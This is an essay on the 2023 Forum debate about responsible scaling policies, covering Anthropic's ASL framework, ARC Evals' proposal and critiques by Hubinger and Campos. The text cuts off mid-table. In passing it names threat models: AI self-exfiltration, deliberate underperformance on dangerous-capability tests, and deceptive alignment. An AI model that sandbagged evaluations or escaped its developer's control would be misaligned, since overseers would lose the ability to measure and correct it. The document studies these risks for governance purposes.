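# The Effective Altruism Forum debate on responsible scaling policies, autumn 2023

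## What Anthropic and ARC Evals proposed in September 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's published statement of which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until they improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had advised Anthropic, argued for such policies in general. Over the next six weeks, Effective Altruism Forum users debated the idea. Some considered it a workable pause on AI development, and others weak risk management. Still others called it safety-washing, which means using safety language or procedures to make risky development look acceptable without making it safe.

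### The Forum and its readers

The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them think AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, and some work at the companies building it or at foundations that fund research on its dangers.

The leading defenders of RSPs declared their ties at the top of their posts. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Evan Hubinger, who posted *RSPs are pauses done right* as evhub (2023), was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC Evals' parent), contributed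 much of the thinking behind RSPs and was one of five trustees whom Anthropic's board had to consult before changing its policy.

Authors also tended to post the same text on LessWrong, a related site with an overlapping readership. Both sites give each post a vote score called karma, which roughly indicates approval among those who voted. Hubinger's post has 93 points on the Forum and 164 on LessWrong. The LessWrong tag page *Responsible Scaling Policies* collects the same arguments with separate comment threads, so a post that drew few comments on the Forum may still have been discussed on LessWrong.

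### Debate Week and the conditional pause

When Anthropic published its policy, the Forum was already debating a pause in AI development. In March 2023, some 30,000 people had signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of AI systems. West (2023), in *Debate series*, cited the letter when inviting researchers and activists to debate the question from 16 September, in what became known as AI Pause Debate Week.

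Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about nearly everything else, including what a pause was. There was little debate between them. "Most people posted their manifesto and went home," Alexander (2023) wrote in *Pause For Thought*. He sorted the participants into five positions: a short pause now, a pause timed for just before dangerous systems arrive, a pause until regulators are ready, a total stop, and no pause. Nobody defended the short pause now, although the open letter had asked for it.

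The exception was the thread under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), which drew 167 comments. The post argued that a global pause was unlikely to achieve its supporters' goals and that enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. It has 141 points, compared with 263 for Holly Elmore's call to take the case for a pause to the public.

The clearest argument for something in between came on 25 September, the day before ARC Evals published. *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the Forum's index of the event, lists "Aim for conditional pauses" under the name AnonResearcherMajorAILab, with 100 points and 42 comments. The anonymous researcher compared several goals by asking how good each would be if it succeeded:

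- Full steam ahead: build as fast as possible. This would drastically raise the risk of existential catastrophe.
- Iterative deployment: release systems, watch for harms, fix them, and withdraw a release that goes badly wrong. This was better, because developers could catch some problems while they were still small.
- A conditional pause: a halt that begins only when a stated danger sign appears and ends when stated protections are in place. This was much better again.
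- An unconditional temporary pause: a halt that begins now, whatever current tests show, for instance by banning any model more powerful than GPT-4. This was clearly worse than a conditional pause.
- An unconditional permanent pause: a lasting ban on all progress towards human-level AI. The researcher tentatively thought this might be the best outcome on the list, and then dropped it as unrealistic.

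A ban based on the size of training runs also has to tighten every year. The researcher used an estimate from the research group Epoch that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year, and cheaper hardware cuts the cost by a further factor of 1.3, for a combined factor of about 3.3. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $1 million in four years, and the legal limit would have to fall at the same speed.

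The main reason for waiting was that safety researchers would have stronger models to study during the pause. The researcher also expected a later pause to last longer, because people would be more willing to stop once they had seen more evidence of danger. Agreement would be easier to reach too, since almost everyone can accept the principle of not building a very dangerous system, and nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to game.

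David Manheim, who favoured banning very large models until an international regime existed, replied that nobody could write down a clear criterion for too much risk. The researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was such a criterion, though a cruder one, and cited Anthropic's week-old policy as proof that a company could commit to something better. Another commenter accepted the argument for pausing at the last safe moment but saw no reason to think that moment hadn't already come.

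According to the researcher, a conditional pause would fail if an AI copied itself out of the developer's computers during training or testing, or if it deliberately did badly on the tests. The researcher thought the chance of either happening before a model could pass ten of ARC Evals' twelve test tasks was "negligible". In a parenthesis, the researcher set aside a third possible failure, in which a company ignores the requirement. That was reasonable for the post's proposal, which was for regulation, but it is much less reasonable for a promise a company makes to itself, which is what Anthropic had just published.

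### Anthropic's version 1.0

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy did not cover slower social harms in which AI plays an indirect part. Anthropic was concerned about people misusing a model and about a model acting on its own in ways nobody intended.

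The framework sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model's level depends on its dangerous capabilities and determines which safeguards are required.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | None |
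| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be of practical use, or no better than a search engine. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, here | Security against opportunistic attackers, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security against criminals and terrorists, expert attempts to break the safeguards before release, monitoring of use |
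| ASL-4 | Undefined. Early guesses: a model that is the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or that can survive and copy itself in the real world | Undefined |

Anthropic set a numerical threshold for autonomy at ASL-3. It listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) or planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five. Anthropic set no number for misuse because it was still working out with biosecurity experts what to measure. It admitted that people disagreed about which threats were realistic and how much added risk mattered.

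These tests are capability evaluations, which check whether a model could do a dangerous task if it tried. Safety evaluations test when it would actually try. Anthropic based ASL-3 on capability because anyone who stole a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, could probably remove its trained refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model therefore counted as ASL-3 if that much extra work would make it dangerous, even if the released version reliably refused.

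Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, its security would be good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state could do so only at significant expense. It also promised not to release such a model unless world-class experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get seriously harmful help from it, and had failed. This is much stronger than promising only to run the tests. Anthropic added in a footnote that even if other companies' language models already posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own to do the same.

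Anthropic's policy did not yet define ASL-4. The company committed to defining the level, and the tests for it, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and compared this approach to building an aeroplane while flying it. Its sketch of the ASL-4 safeguards included an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine its developer's safety measures. This was the hardest part of the policy, because no one knew how to make such a case in 2023.

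Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet the safeguards required at their level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) presented this commitment as an incentive to solve the safety problem, since doing so would unlock further scaling, and said there might be a "race to the top" if other labs copied the scheme.

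#### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic is training a new model and its ASL-3 security is six months from ready. Anthropic tests the model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power the run would have needed without any improvement in training methods, and also every three months. It aims for the tests to give a first warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous.

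If the alarm point is 1 and the danger point is 6, a model tested at 0.9 might pass two of the five tasks, and training would continue. At the next scheduled test, at 3.6, it might pass four. It would then be beyond the alarm point but still short of the danger point. Even in the worst case, where a test falls just before the alarm point, the next one comes just before 4. This calculation holds if the buffer really is sixfold, which Anthropic could aim for but not guarantee.

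Since the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic must stop training and study the model. If it finds that the model is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security is in place and the company has published its definition of ASL-4. If the model has already passed the danger point, Anthropic must lock down the weights at once, and senior executives meet to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic may also conclude that the test was too sensitive, a decision it makes itself while its own training run is halted. It then writes a new test, updates the policy and resumes training.

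#### Changing the policy

Anthropic's board of directors had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The board did not need the trust's consent, though the trust was due to choose a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic also had to publish changes before they took effect.

Anthropic foresaw loosening the rules substantially in one case, an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would argue its case in public as far as it could. Critics would soon attack a broader version of this exception as an escape clause, because it would let a developer exceed its own limits if less careful competitors were judged a greater danger. Anthropic's ordinary power to amend its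 policy was wider than the emergency exception and mattered more in the end. When the company removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, the Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) pointed out that it had always been able to revise its commitments.

### ARC Evals' "pragmatic middle ground"

ARC Evals was then preparing to leave the Alignment Research Center, and it later became the independent organisation METR. Its post of 26 September is now on METR's site as *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The post described, under five headings, what any good set of rules should contain, whereas Anthropic had written rules for one company.

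*Limits* are the specific observations that would show it is unsafe to keep scaling. One of ARC Evals' examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon. *Protections* are the measures needed to contain that ability. They must prevent users, including the company's own staff, from getting such help, and prevent thieves from taking the weights. *Evaluation* is the procedure for catching early warning signs promptly. *Response* is what the developer does when a model passes a limit and the developer can't quickly put adequate protections in place. In the bioweapon case, a developer that couldn't block misuse would not deploy the model even internally, and one that couldn't secure the weights would not build more models like it until it could. *Accountability* covers how outsiders can check that the developer is doing all this, and how the developer avoids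 rushed or opaque changes to the rules.

Anthropic's document covered every heading, but it covered accountability in the least detail. It provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer who would report quarterly to the board and the trust, and Anthropic promised to publish test results where possible. The document mentioned external audits only in its sketch of ASL-4.

ARC Evals went further than Anthropic on the extreme cases. It said that if an AI could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so quickly lead to one that could, adequate protections might require advances in basic science that could take a long and unpredictable time. An RSP might then commit its developer to pause indefinitely.

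The original post called this approach "a pragmatic middle ground" between two camps. One thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted measures such as a moratorium. The other thought it was too early to worry about catastrophic capabilities. ARC Evals suggested that the two camps could stop arguing about how likely the danger was and agree on what to measure. Development would halt if the dangerous abilities appeared and continue if they didn't. METR now hosts a version edited on 26 October, after readers complained that the framing misled people. It replaces the phrase with "broad appeal" and says that RSPs are not a substitute for regulation.

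The proposal depends on tests that detect danger well before it causes harm. People who expect the tests to do so give up little by accepting the proposal, but those who expect the tests to miss it would have to rely on measurements they don't trust. ARC Evals acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new and that reliable ones might not be developed.

### The first replies

Few people replied when links to the two documents appeared on the Forum, and most who did were pleased. The poster who shared Anthropic's policy called it "big news" and added "Yay Anthropic". That post has 25 points and four comments, one of them an automatic summary. Nobody in the thread asked whether the promise to pause would hold. The only question came from a reader who wondered whether one-year terms would leave the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust constantly searching for their successors.

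Commenters examined ARC Evals' post more closely. One was excited because commitments made in advance help labs plan and coordinate, and because people who think the risk is tiny should still be able to agree on what would count as a warning sign. Another liked setting the measures publicly in advance, since that makes the standards harder to change later, but objected to ARC Evals' diagram, which showed protections staying ahead of dangerous capabilities. This commenter questioned whether that had ever happened, and thought capabilities had so far come first, with protections following to a smaller degree.

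The same commenter wanted the sharp line between safe and dangerous to be drawn as a blurred one. The commenter argued that the real danger lay in "unknown unknowns", which nobody can plot on a graph in advance, and that people tend to assume an AI will acquire abilities in the same order as a human. If the order is different, the warning signs will come in the wrong order too. Anthropic's sample tasks are open to this objection because the company graded their difficulty by how many hours a human expert would need.

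## Evan Hubinger's case that a scaling policy is a better pause

On 14 October 2023 Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, described how company promises like that one could become binding law. His job at Anthropic was to build deliberately flawed models and study how AI systems go wrong. He had earlier spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI.

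Hubinger welcomed the campaign for a pause because it built public support for regulation. But he complained that the campaigners had no coherent policy to offer governments or companies, whereas RSPs were a definite policy that both could adopt.

### From promises to law

The plan has five steps:

1. AI companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet stated targets for safety and security. For models that might be able to take over from humans, the companies admit that nobody yet knows what the target should be.
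2. Governments see the system in place and turn it into hard regulation.
3. Before anyone has to fill in the missing target, researchers learn to test whether they understand a model well enough to rule out hidden dangers. One such danger is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that helps it pursue other aims later.
4. Governments make those tests compulsory for any model that might be capable of takeover.
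5. Companies that reach such models either pass the tests or stay stopped. If they are stuck, they have to move resources from scaling into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, though he didn't expect it to happen by default. He thought careful engineers could already make capability evaluations reliable. Nobody could yet do that for safety evaluations, so scaling policies would have to rely on capability evaluations until somebody could.

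Hubinger's case was largely political. He argued that companies and governments give up future gains more readily than present ones, so they might agree now to strict rules for models that don't exist yet. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can agree too, because if they are right the limits will never restrict anyone. He also thought voluntary promises were one of the best ways to start regulation, because when 80% of companies have accepted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it, a government can easily see that it should hold the rest to the same standard.

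Hubinger also argued that an early success, even one with obvious gaps, would make the next one easier. He based this on research finding that US presidents' victories in Congress tend to lead to further victories instead of using up their influence. He made the same point against Simeon Campos, a critic of RSPs, arguing that new chances to regulate would keep arising.

Hubinger expected most dangerous abilities to rise together. That would have simplified the scheme, because testing for any one of them would be enough, and companies could choose the ones that policymakers found most alarming. A LessWrong commenter objected that once companies have to pass a particular test, they will try to suppress the ability it measures, and the abilities will no longer rise together. Hubinger had allowed in his post that he might be wrong, and said researchers could measure the correlation and change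 course if it failed.

### A pause needs an ending

*RSPs are pauses done right* takes its title from its central argument. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some idea of what would end it, and Hubinger advised them to campaign for RSPs that contain that condition. In another comment, he said he wasn't sure what a pause without such a condition would mean.

This is a good argument against someone who wants a six-month pause and has no plan for what follows. But it only addresses how a pause ends, and people also disagree about when one should begin. Under an RSP, the halt begins when a model sets off an alarm. Someone who wants to halt today and resume when researchers can show that the next model is safe already has a condition for resuming, but they would need an RSP whose alarm had already gone off, which Anthropic's policy doesn't give them.

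Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted an indefinite stop, but he thought it unrealistic for the time being. He suggested that they too should work through RSPs, with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet". A condition that nobody can satisfy does produce a permanent stop, but companies would be much less likely to accept it than an ordinary RSP. They were supposed to accept RSPs because they would lose nothing today and could carry on once they had done the safety work. A company that knows it can never meet the threshold has no such reason to sign, so people who rephrased their demand this way would face the same opposition as before.

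Hubinger called pause advocacy nebulous, but his own plan was also vague on its most important point, because he deliberately left the resumption condition blank for the most dangerous models. On LessWrong he explained that any measure of understanding written down in 2023 would be easy to game, so it was better to admit that nobody knew what belonged there. That defence is reasonable, but pause campaigners could use it too. One commenter wanted scaling to resume when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build safe AI, and pointed out that nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark.

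### Aguirre, Colbourn and Scholl

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, wrote the most popular reply to Hubinger's post on the Forum. He did have a condition for resuming, which was that a developer should first show outsiders that scaling was safe. This reverses the burden of proof, because Hubinger's early steps let a company scale until its tests reveal a danger. Aguirre also objected to presuming that a pause would be temporary, because developers might already not know how to make the next generation safe, and doing so might not even be possible.

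Aguirre also doubted that a company could be trusted to decide when to end its own pause. The competition that drives companies to scale also discourages them from pausing and encourages them to resume as soon as they can. Both men wanted regulation to set the limits eventually, but until it does, the company deciding when to end a pause is also losing money by waiting. Hubinger didn't reply to Aguirre on the Forum.

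On LessWrong, Joe Collman suggested as a partial remedy that each company publish one policy it would follow alone and a stricter one it would follow if its rivals agreed. Hubinger, who said he was not a lawyer, thought antitrust rules made this impossible unless the White House created an exemption.

Greg Colbourn was angrier. Hubinger had written that companies don't know how to respond to pause campaigners, because the campaigners aren't clearly asking for any particular policy. "Stop building bigger AIs!" Colbourn replied. "It's that simple." He said people could work out later whether and how to restart, and compared the companies to fossil fuel firms that claim not to know what they can do about climate change.

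Colbourn was right that the demand is clear enough for a company to follow immediately. A regulator would have to define "bigger" and keep tightening the definition as training became more efficient, but that is a drafting problem. Colbourn could even accept Hubinger's idea of impossible thresholds, provided RSPs lasted, but he thought AI had already passed the point where development should stop.

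Adam Scholl supported Colbourn by quoting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told an interviewer that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl took this to mean that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they constrained scaling so little. That seems a fair reading, but Hubinger had openly presented the same feature as an advantage in his post. Whether it is an advantage depends on how well the tests identify when slowing down is necessary.

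### Were Anthropic's pause conditions clear?

Akash Wasil wrote a long criticism of Hubinger's post on LessWrong. He called the post the clearest account of RSPs so far, but feared it would give policymakers too favourable an impression of them. He wanted companies to name their tests, the score at which they would stop, and the score at which they could start again.

Two weeks later, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, Wasil made the complaint about Anthropic in particular. He wrote that its policy did not make clear under what conditions the company would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would let it continue.

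Hubinger replied that Wasil evidently hadn't read the policy, and said he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". He quoted Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its scaling outran its safety procedures, the ASL-3 requirements, and the definition of an ASL-3 model. He didn't think these conditions were enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, but he thought calling them unclear was plainly false.

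A Forum reader objected to Hubinger's tone, and found that only the last of the quoted passages gave a specific condition for pausing and that none specified how long a pause would last. On LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, made a more serious objection. He argued that Anthropic's security requirements were a checklist the company could complete whenever it liked. Completing it would cost money, but he couldn't see how Anthropic would ever want to scale and be unable to. He also pointed out that Anthropic had not yet written the rules for ASL-4.

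Hubinger conceded that the policy didn't yet detail any conditions for stopping training apart from security, and that it was a relatively weak commitment to a scaling pause. But he insisted that Anthropic would have to stop if it reached ASL-3 before finishing the checklist. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, where the probability of a pause of at least a month was at one point 35%. Anthropic brought in its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without announcing a pause.

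Hubinger was right that the text of the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if the required protections weren't ready. Williams and Freund describe it the same way in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But Wasil had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and no one could tell that from the text, because the company could rewrite the policy.

After Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, Habryka brought up the old exchange in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Hubinger answered that he had only been correcting a claim about what the document said, and that whether Anthropic might change it was a separate matter. Habryka replied that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. I think most readers would have taken Wasil to be asking about that condition.

 

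### Can developers make capability evaluations reliable?

Until the third step of Hubinger's plan, almost everything depends on capability evaluations. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, commented on Hubinger's post on 22 November to dispute the claim that developers could already run them reliably. He argued that new ways of getting more out of a model appear often and unpredictably, as with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model that can use tools or write code may also do things that nobody could predict by testing the model alone. Developers have privileged access to their own models, but they are competing with the ingenuity of the whole world. Krueger thought it would take years of research to find out how far Hubinger's claim was true.

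Hubinger replied within hours and admitted his statement was probably too strong. He still thought the problem was manageable, for three reasons. First, gains from scaffolding (the prompts, tools and software around a model) were generally small compared with those from scaling, and chain-of-thought was "just not that helpful on most tasks". Second, testers could look directly for abilities that would make scaffolding much more effective, such as a model correcting its own errors. Third, a company could keep its largest model in-house, or share it only with a few partners whose scaffolding it could test.

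The remark about chain-of-thought was defensible in 2023. Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and found that chain-of-thought had large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. Developers then began training models to reason at length instead of just prompting them to. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model also learned to recheck its own steps, which is close to the ability Hubinger had suggested watching for.

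DeepSeek later put the cost of that training at $294,000 for the finished reasoning model, about 5% of the roughly $5.6 million it had reported for the underlying model. Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 only allowed for improvements costing less than 1% as much as the original training, so testers who kept to that limit could have missed much of the gain. Because its policy required testing every three months, Anthropic would have another chance to catch such a jump in its own models, but not in a stolen copy.

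Hubinger's comparison between scaffolding and scaling has held up better. The research group Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that changing only the scaffold could move a model's score on a standard coding test by more than ten percentage points. That is enough to push a model across a threshold, though much less than the improvement between the models of 2023 and 2025.

A model could also look safer than it is by deliberately doing badly on a test for dangerous abilities. Hubinger wanted companies to provide evidence that their evaluations were done properly, for instance by using an external auditor. An auditor can check whether the company made a serious effort to test the model, but will find it harder to tell whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

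### What became of the five steps

Other companies did follow Anthropic. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul signed commitments that included a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Governments then passed laws that required documentation and reporting but not pauses in development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027.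 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

None of the three laws sets a danger threshold at which a developer must pause. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a firm promise to pause would have some legal force. But the company decides what to promise, and it can amend the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, since its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But signing is voluntary, and the companies set their own criteria for what is acceptable.

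Hubinger had hoped for government rules even stronger than the companies' own, but by 2026 he had largely given up that hope. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their turning into regulation, that this was now extremely unlikely, and that people should give the case less weight.

The last three steps haven't happened either. None of these laws requires a test based on understanding a model's internals, and developers still have no such test that can rule out deceptive alignment. Anthropic still relied on capability evaluations. Hubinger wrote that the company tested Claude Opus 4 against its ASL-4 thresholds before release and found that the model didn't reach them. He had assigned this kind of reassurance to the first step, and it becomes weaker as models become more capable.

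## Simeon Campos's comparison with standard risk management

Hubinger's plan depended mostly on capability evaluations. In other dangerous industries, such tests come late in a longer procedure. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), published on 25 October, Simeon Campos argued that AI companies had skipped the earlier parts. Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards for European and international bodies, and several months studying safety rules in other industries, mainly nuclear power. The post has 42 points on the Forum, less than half as many as Hubinger's.

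### Six steps and a standard

Campos described ordinary risk management as six steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, in terms of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.
2. List everything that could go wrong.
3. Estimate the likelihood and severity of each item, and compare them with the limit.
4. Change the project until every risk is within the limit.
5. Keep monitoring, in case the estimates were wrong or the list was incomplete.
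6. Tell the people affected what risks they face and what the organisation is doing about them.

Campos thought RSPs were using capability evaluations, which belong in the monitoring step, in place of a risk estimate. Nuclear regulators in the United States, by contrast, start with a numerical limit, requiring a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Campos quoted about one in a million for the best plants then running. Engineers can defend such figures because they understand how reactors fail, but nobody could defend such an estimate for a large language model. In risk management, that ignorance counts against the developer.

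Campos then compared ARC Evals' headings with ISO 31000, a general guideline on managing risk from the International Organization for Standardization.

| ARC Evals' heading | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Criteria for how much risk, and what type, the organisation will accept | Any likelihoods, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
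| Protections and evaluation | Analysis of causes, likelihoods and consequences, checked against the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including abilities that are dangerous in combination |
| Response | A treatment plan with reasons, resources and deadlines | A level that the risk has to fall to. Anthropic's ASL-3 security might still let Russia or China steal the weights |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before the danger arises. Anthropic promised test results only after release |

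Campos admitted that ISO 31000 was a low bar. Most people working on EU standards considered it weak, and experts from the medical device industry considered it extremely weak. It also lets an organisation choose its own criteria, so a company could accept a 2% annual chance of catastrophe and still follow the guideline, provided it wrote that figure down.

### What "unlikely" promises

Campos listed the missing numbers first among the three failures he thought most serious. In version 1.0 of its policy, for example, Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" and unlikely to get past even simple security measures. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and thought the other two figures alarmingly high.

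Suppose a company builds ten such models, each with the same independent chance of escaping. If that chance is 1 in 10, at least one model will escape about 65% of the time. If it is 1 in 1,000, the figure is about 1%. Anthropic's sentence is consistent with both. In the company's defence, a model would have to get past the security and also survive outside. If each had an independent 1-in-10 chance, the combined chance would be 1 in 100, but it is probably higher because a model good enough to get out is also more likely to survive.

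Campos had the same complaint about ARC Evals' example of a biological danger sign, which was a model that let most people with a life sciences degree match specialists at developing bioweapons. He asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could, which nobody can answer without a stated level of acceptable risk.

One objection is that any number would have been a guess. Version 1.0 contained one numerical safety margin, a sixfold buffer between the alarm point and the danger point, but a year later Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Campos had anticipated the objection, arguing that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to learn from and got better at estimating by doing it. He would have accepted a rough scale on which each category spanned a factor of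 ten or more. Rough estimates could still be badly wrong, but outsiders could at least see what they were disagreeing with.

Anthropic now publishes regular reports that it says quantify risk. The headings for the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) still use phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

### Risks that nobody listed

Campos's second complaint was that RSPs had no process for finding unforeseen risks. The engineers at Chernobyl hadn't believed the accident was possible, and at Fukushima many things went wrong at once. A company that tests only for a few named dangers could miss either kind of failure.

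Anthropic had conceded part of this in version 1.0, saying that it didn't expect its tests to be comprehensive and had concentrated on the threats it thought would arise first. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and promised instead to argue each time that a model was far enough from being dangerous. This moved Anthropic closer to Campos's position, but also left more to the company's judgement.

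### The escape clause

The third failure was what Campos called the "white knight clause". ARC Evals's September post had suggested that a developer might continue past its limits if it believed the risks from other developers' scaling were "unacceptably high". The developer would first have to exhaust other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe.

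Anthropic's exception was narrower, covering only an extreme emergency such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. ARC Evals wanted the developer to inform the authorities, while Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with them.

Campos was glad that Anthropic had weakened the clause, but he thought ARC Evals' version was "effectively killing commitments", because every company considers itself one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to be at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta and Mistral would say they were stopping power from becoming concentrated. He didn't expect the duty to inform the state to deter anyone, since a state that was paying attention wouldn't need a company to intervene.

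ARC Evals was trying to solve a real problem, because a rule that stops only careful developers lets careless ones take the lead. Campos answered that no company should decide whether to increase catastrophic risk for everybody else. That is a good reason to want regulation, but it leaves open what a careful company should do while there is none.

### Estimates of 1% to 5% a year

Campos asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. He reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%, assuming that developers remained as bad at measuring capabilities as they were in 2023. He didn't say how many people he asked, who they were or how he worded the question. People who know a critic of AI companies are probably more worried than most experts, so the figures show little beyond what some informed people feared.

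Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and the following 18 months passed without a catastrophe of this kind. If the risk were 1% a year, 18 months would pass without one 98.5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 1.5). At 5% a year, the figure would be about 93%. Someone who had thought a 5% risk and no risk equally likely should now consider the 5% risk 48% likely, down from 50%. Also, nobody would be around to record an extinction.

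Anthropic had also changed the meaning of ASL-3 by then. In October 2024 it redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards rather than types of model. It also decided that low-level autonomy, one of the two original triggers for ASL-3, didn't warrant ASL-3 safeguards and would only prompt further testing.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The company activated the protections as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low, though it had not established that the risk was high. The people Campos asked may therefore have had a more dangerous system in mind than the ones Anthropic has since released.

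### A new name, a forecast and Hubinger's reply

Campos wanted to keep ARC Evals' work on threats and Anthropic's list of safeguards, which he thought would be useful inside a standard risk framework. He proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments", because he argued that the word "scaling" implied the result of the safety test before anyone had run it. He also wanted each company to say that it couldn't show its measures were sufficient, and to point to a separate document describing measures that would be.

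He also proposed a way to check Anthropic's claim that its safeguards matched the danger. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with no conflicts of interest. The panel would estimate the annual chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chance that a stolen model would then leak or help someone build a bioweapon. It would also estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests gave a warning. Anthropic could keep the theft estimates private, but the method would be public.

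Hubinger, replying as evhub, found the post "very frustrating". He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but said that nobody was disagreeing about that. He saw the question as whether weak laws would make stronger ones easier to pass, as he had argued in his own post. Campos had addressed this in only a short paragraph, arguing that dangerous systems would arrive before governments had time to revise a bad first law.

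Neither Hubinger nor Campos could prove his case in 2023. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, later wrote that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does. This supports Hubinger's view that voluntary practice can lead to law, but also Campos's worry, since weak practices would then lead to weak laws.

### Did the commitments get stricter?

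Campos didn't expect companies to adopt ambitious policies without government intervention. When defenders said that the first versions would improve, he asked for evidence of any industry doing this within five years. The nearest case he could think of was aviation, which had taken decades and many crashes. Anthropic's record of its own changes is mixed:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
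| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of every three; low-level autonomy no longer triggers ASL-3 | A threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research |
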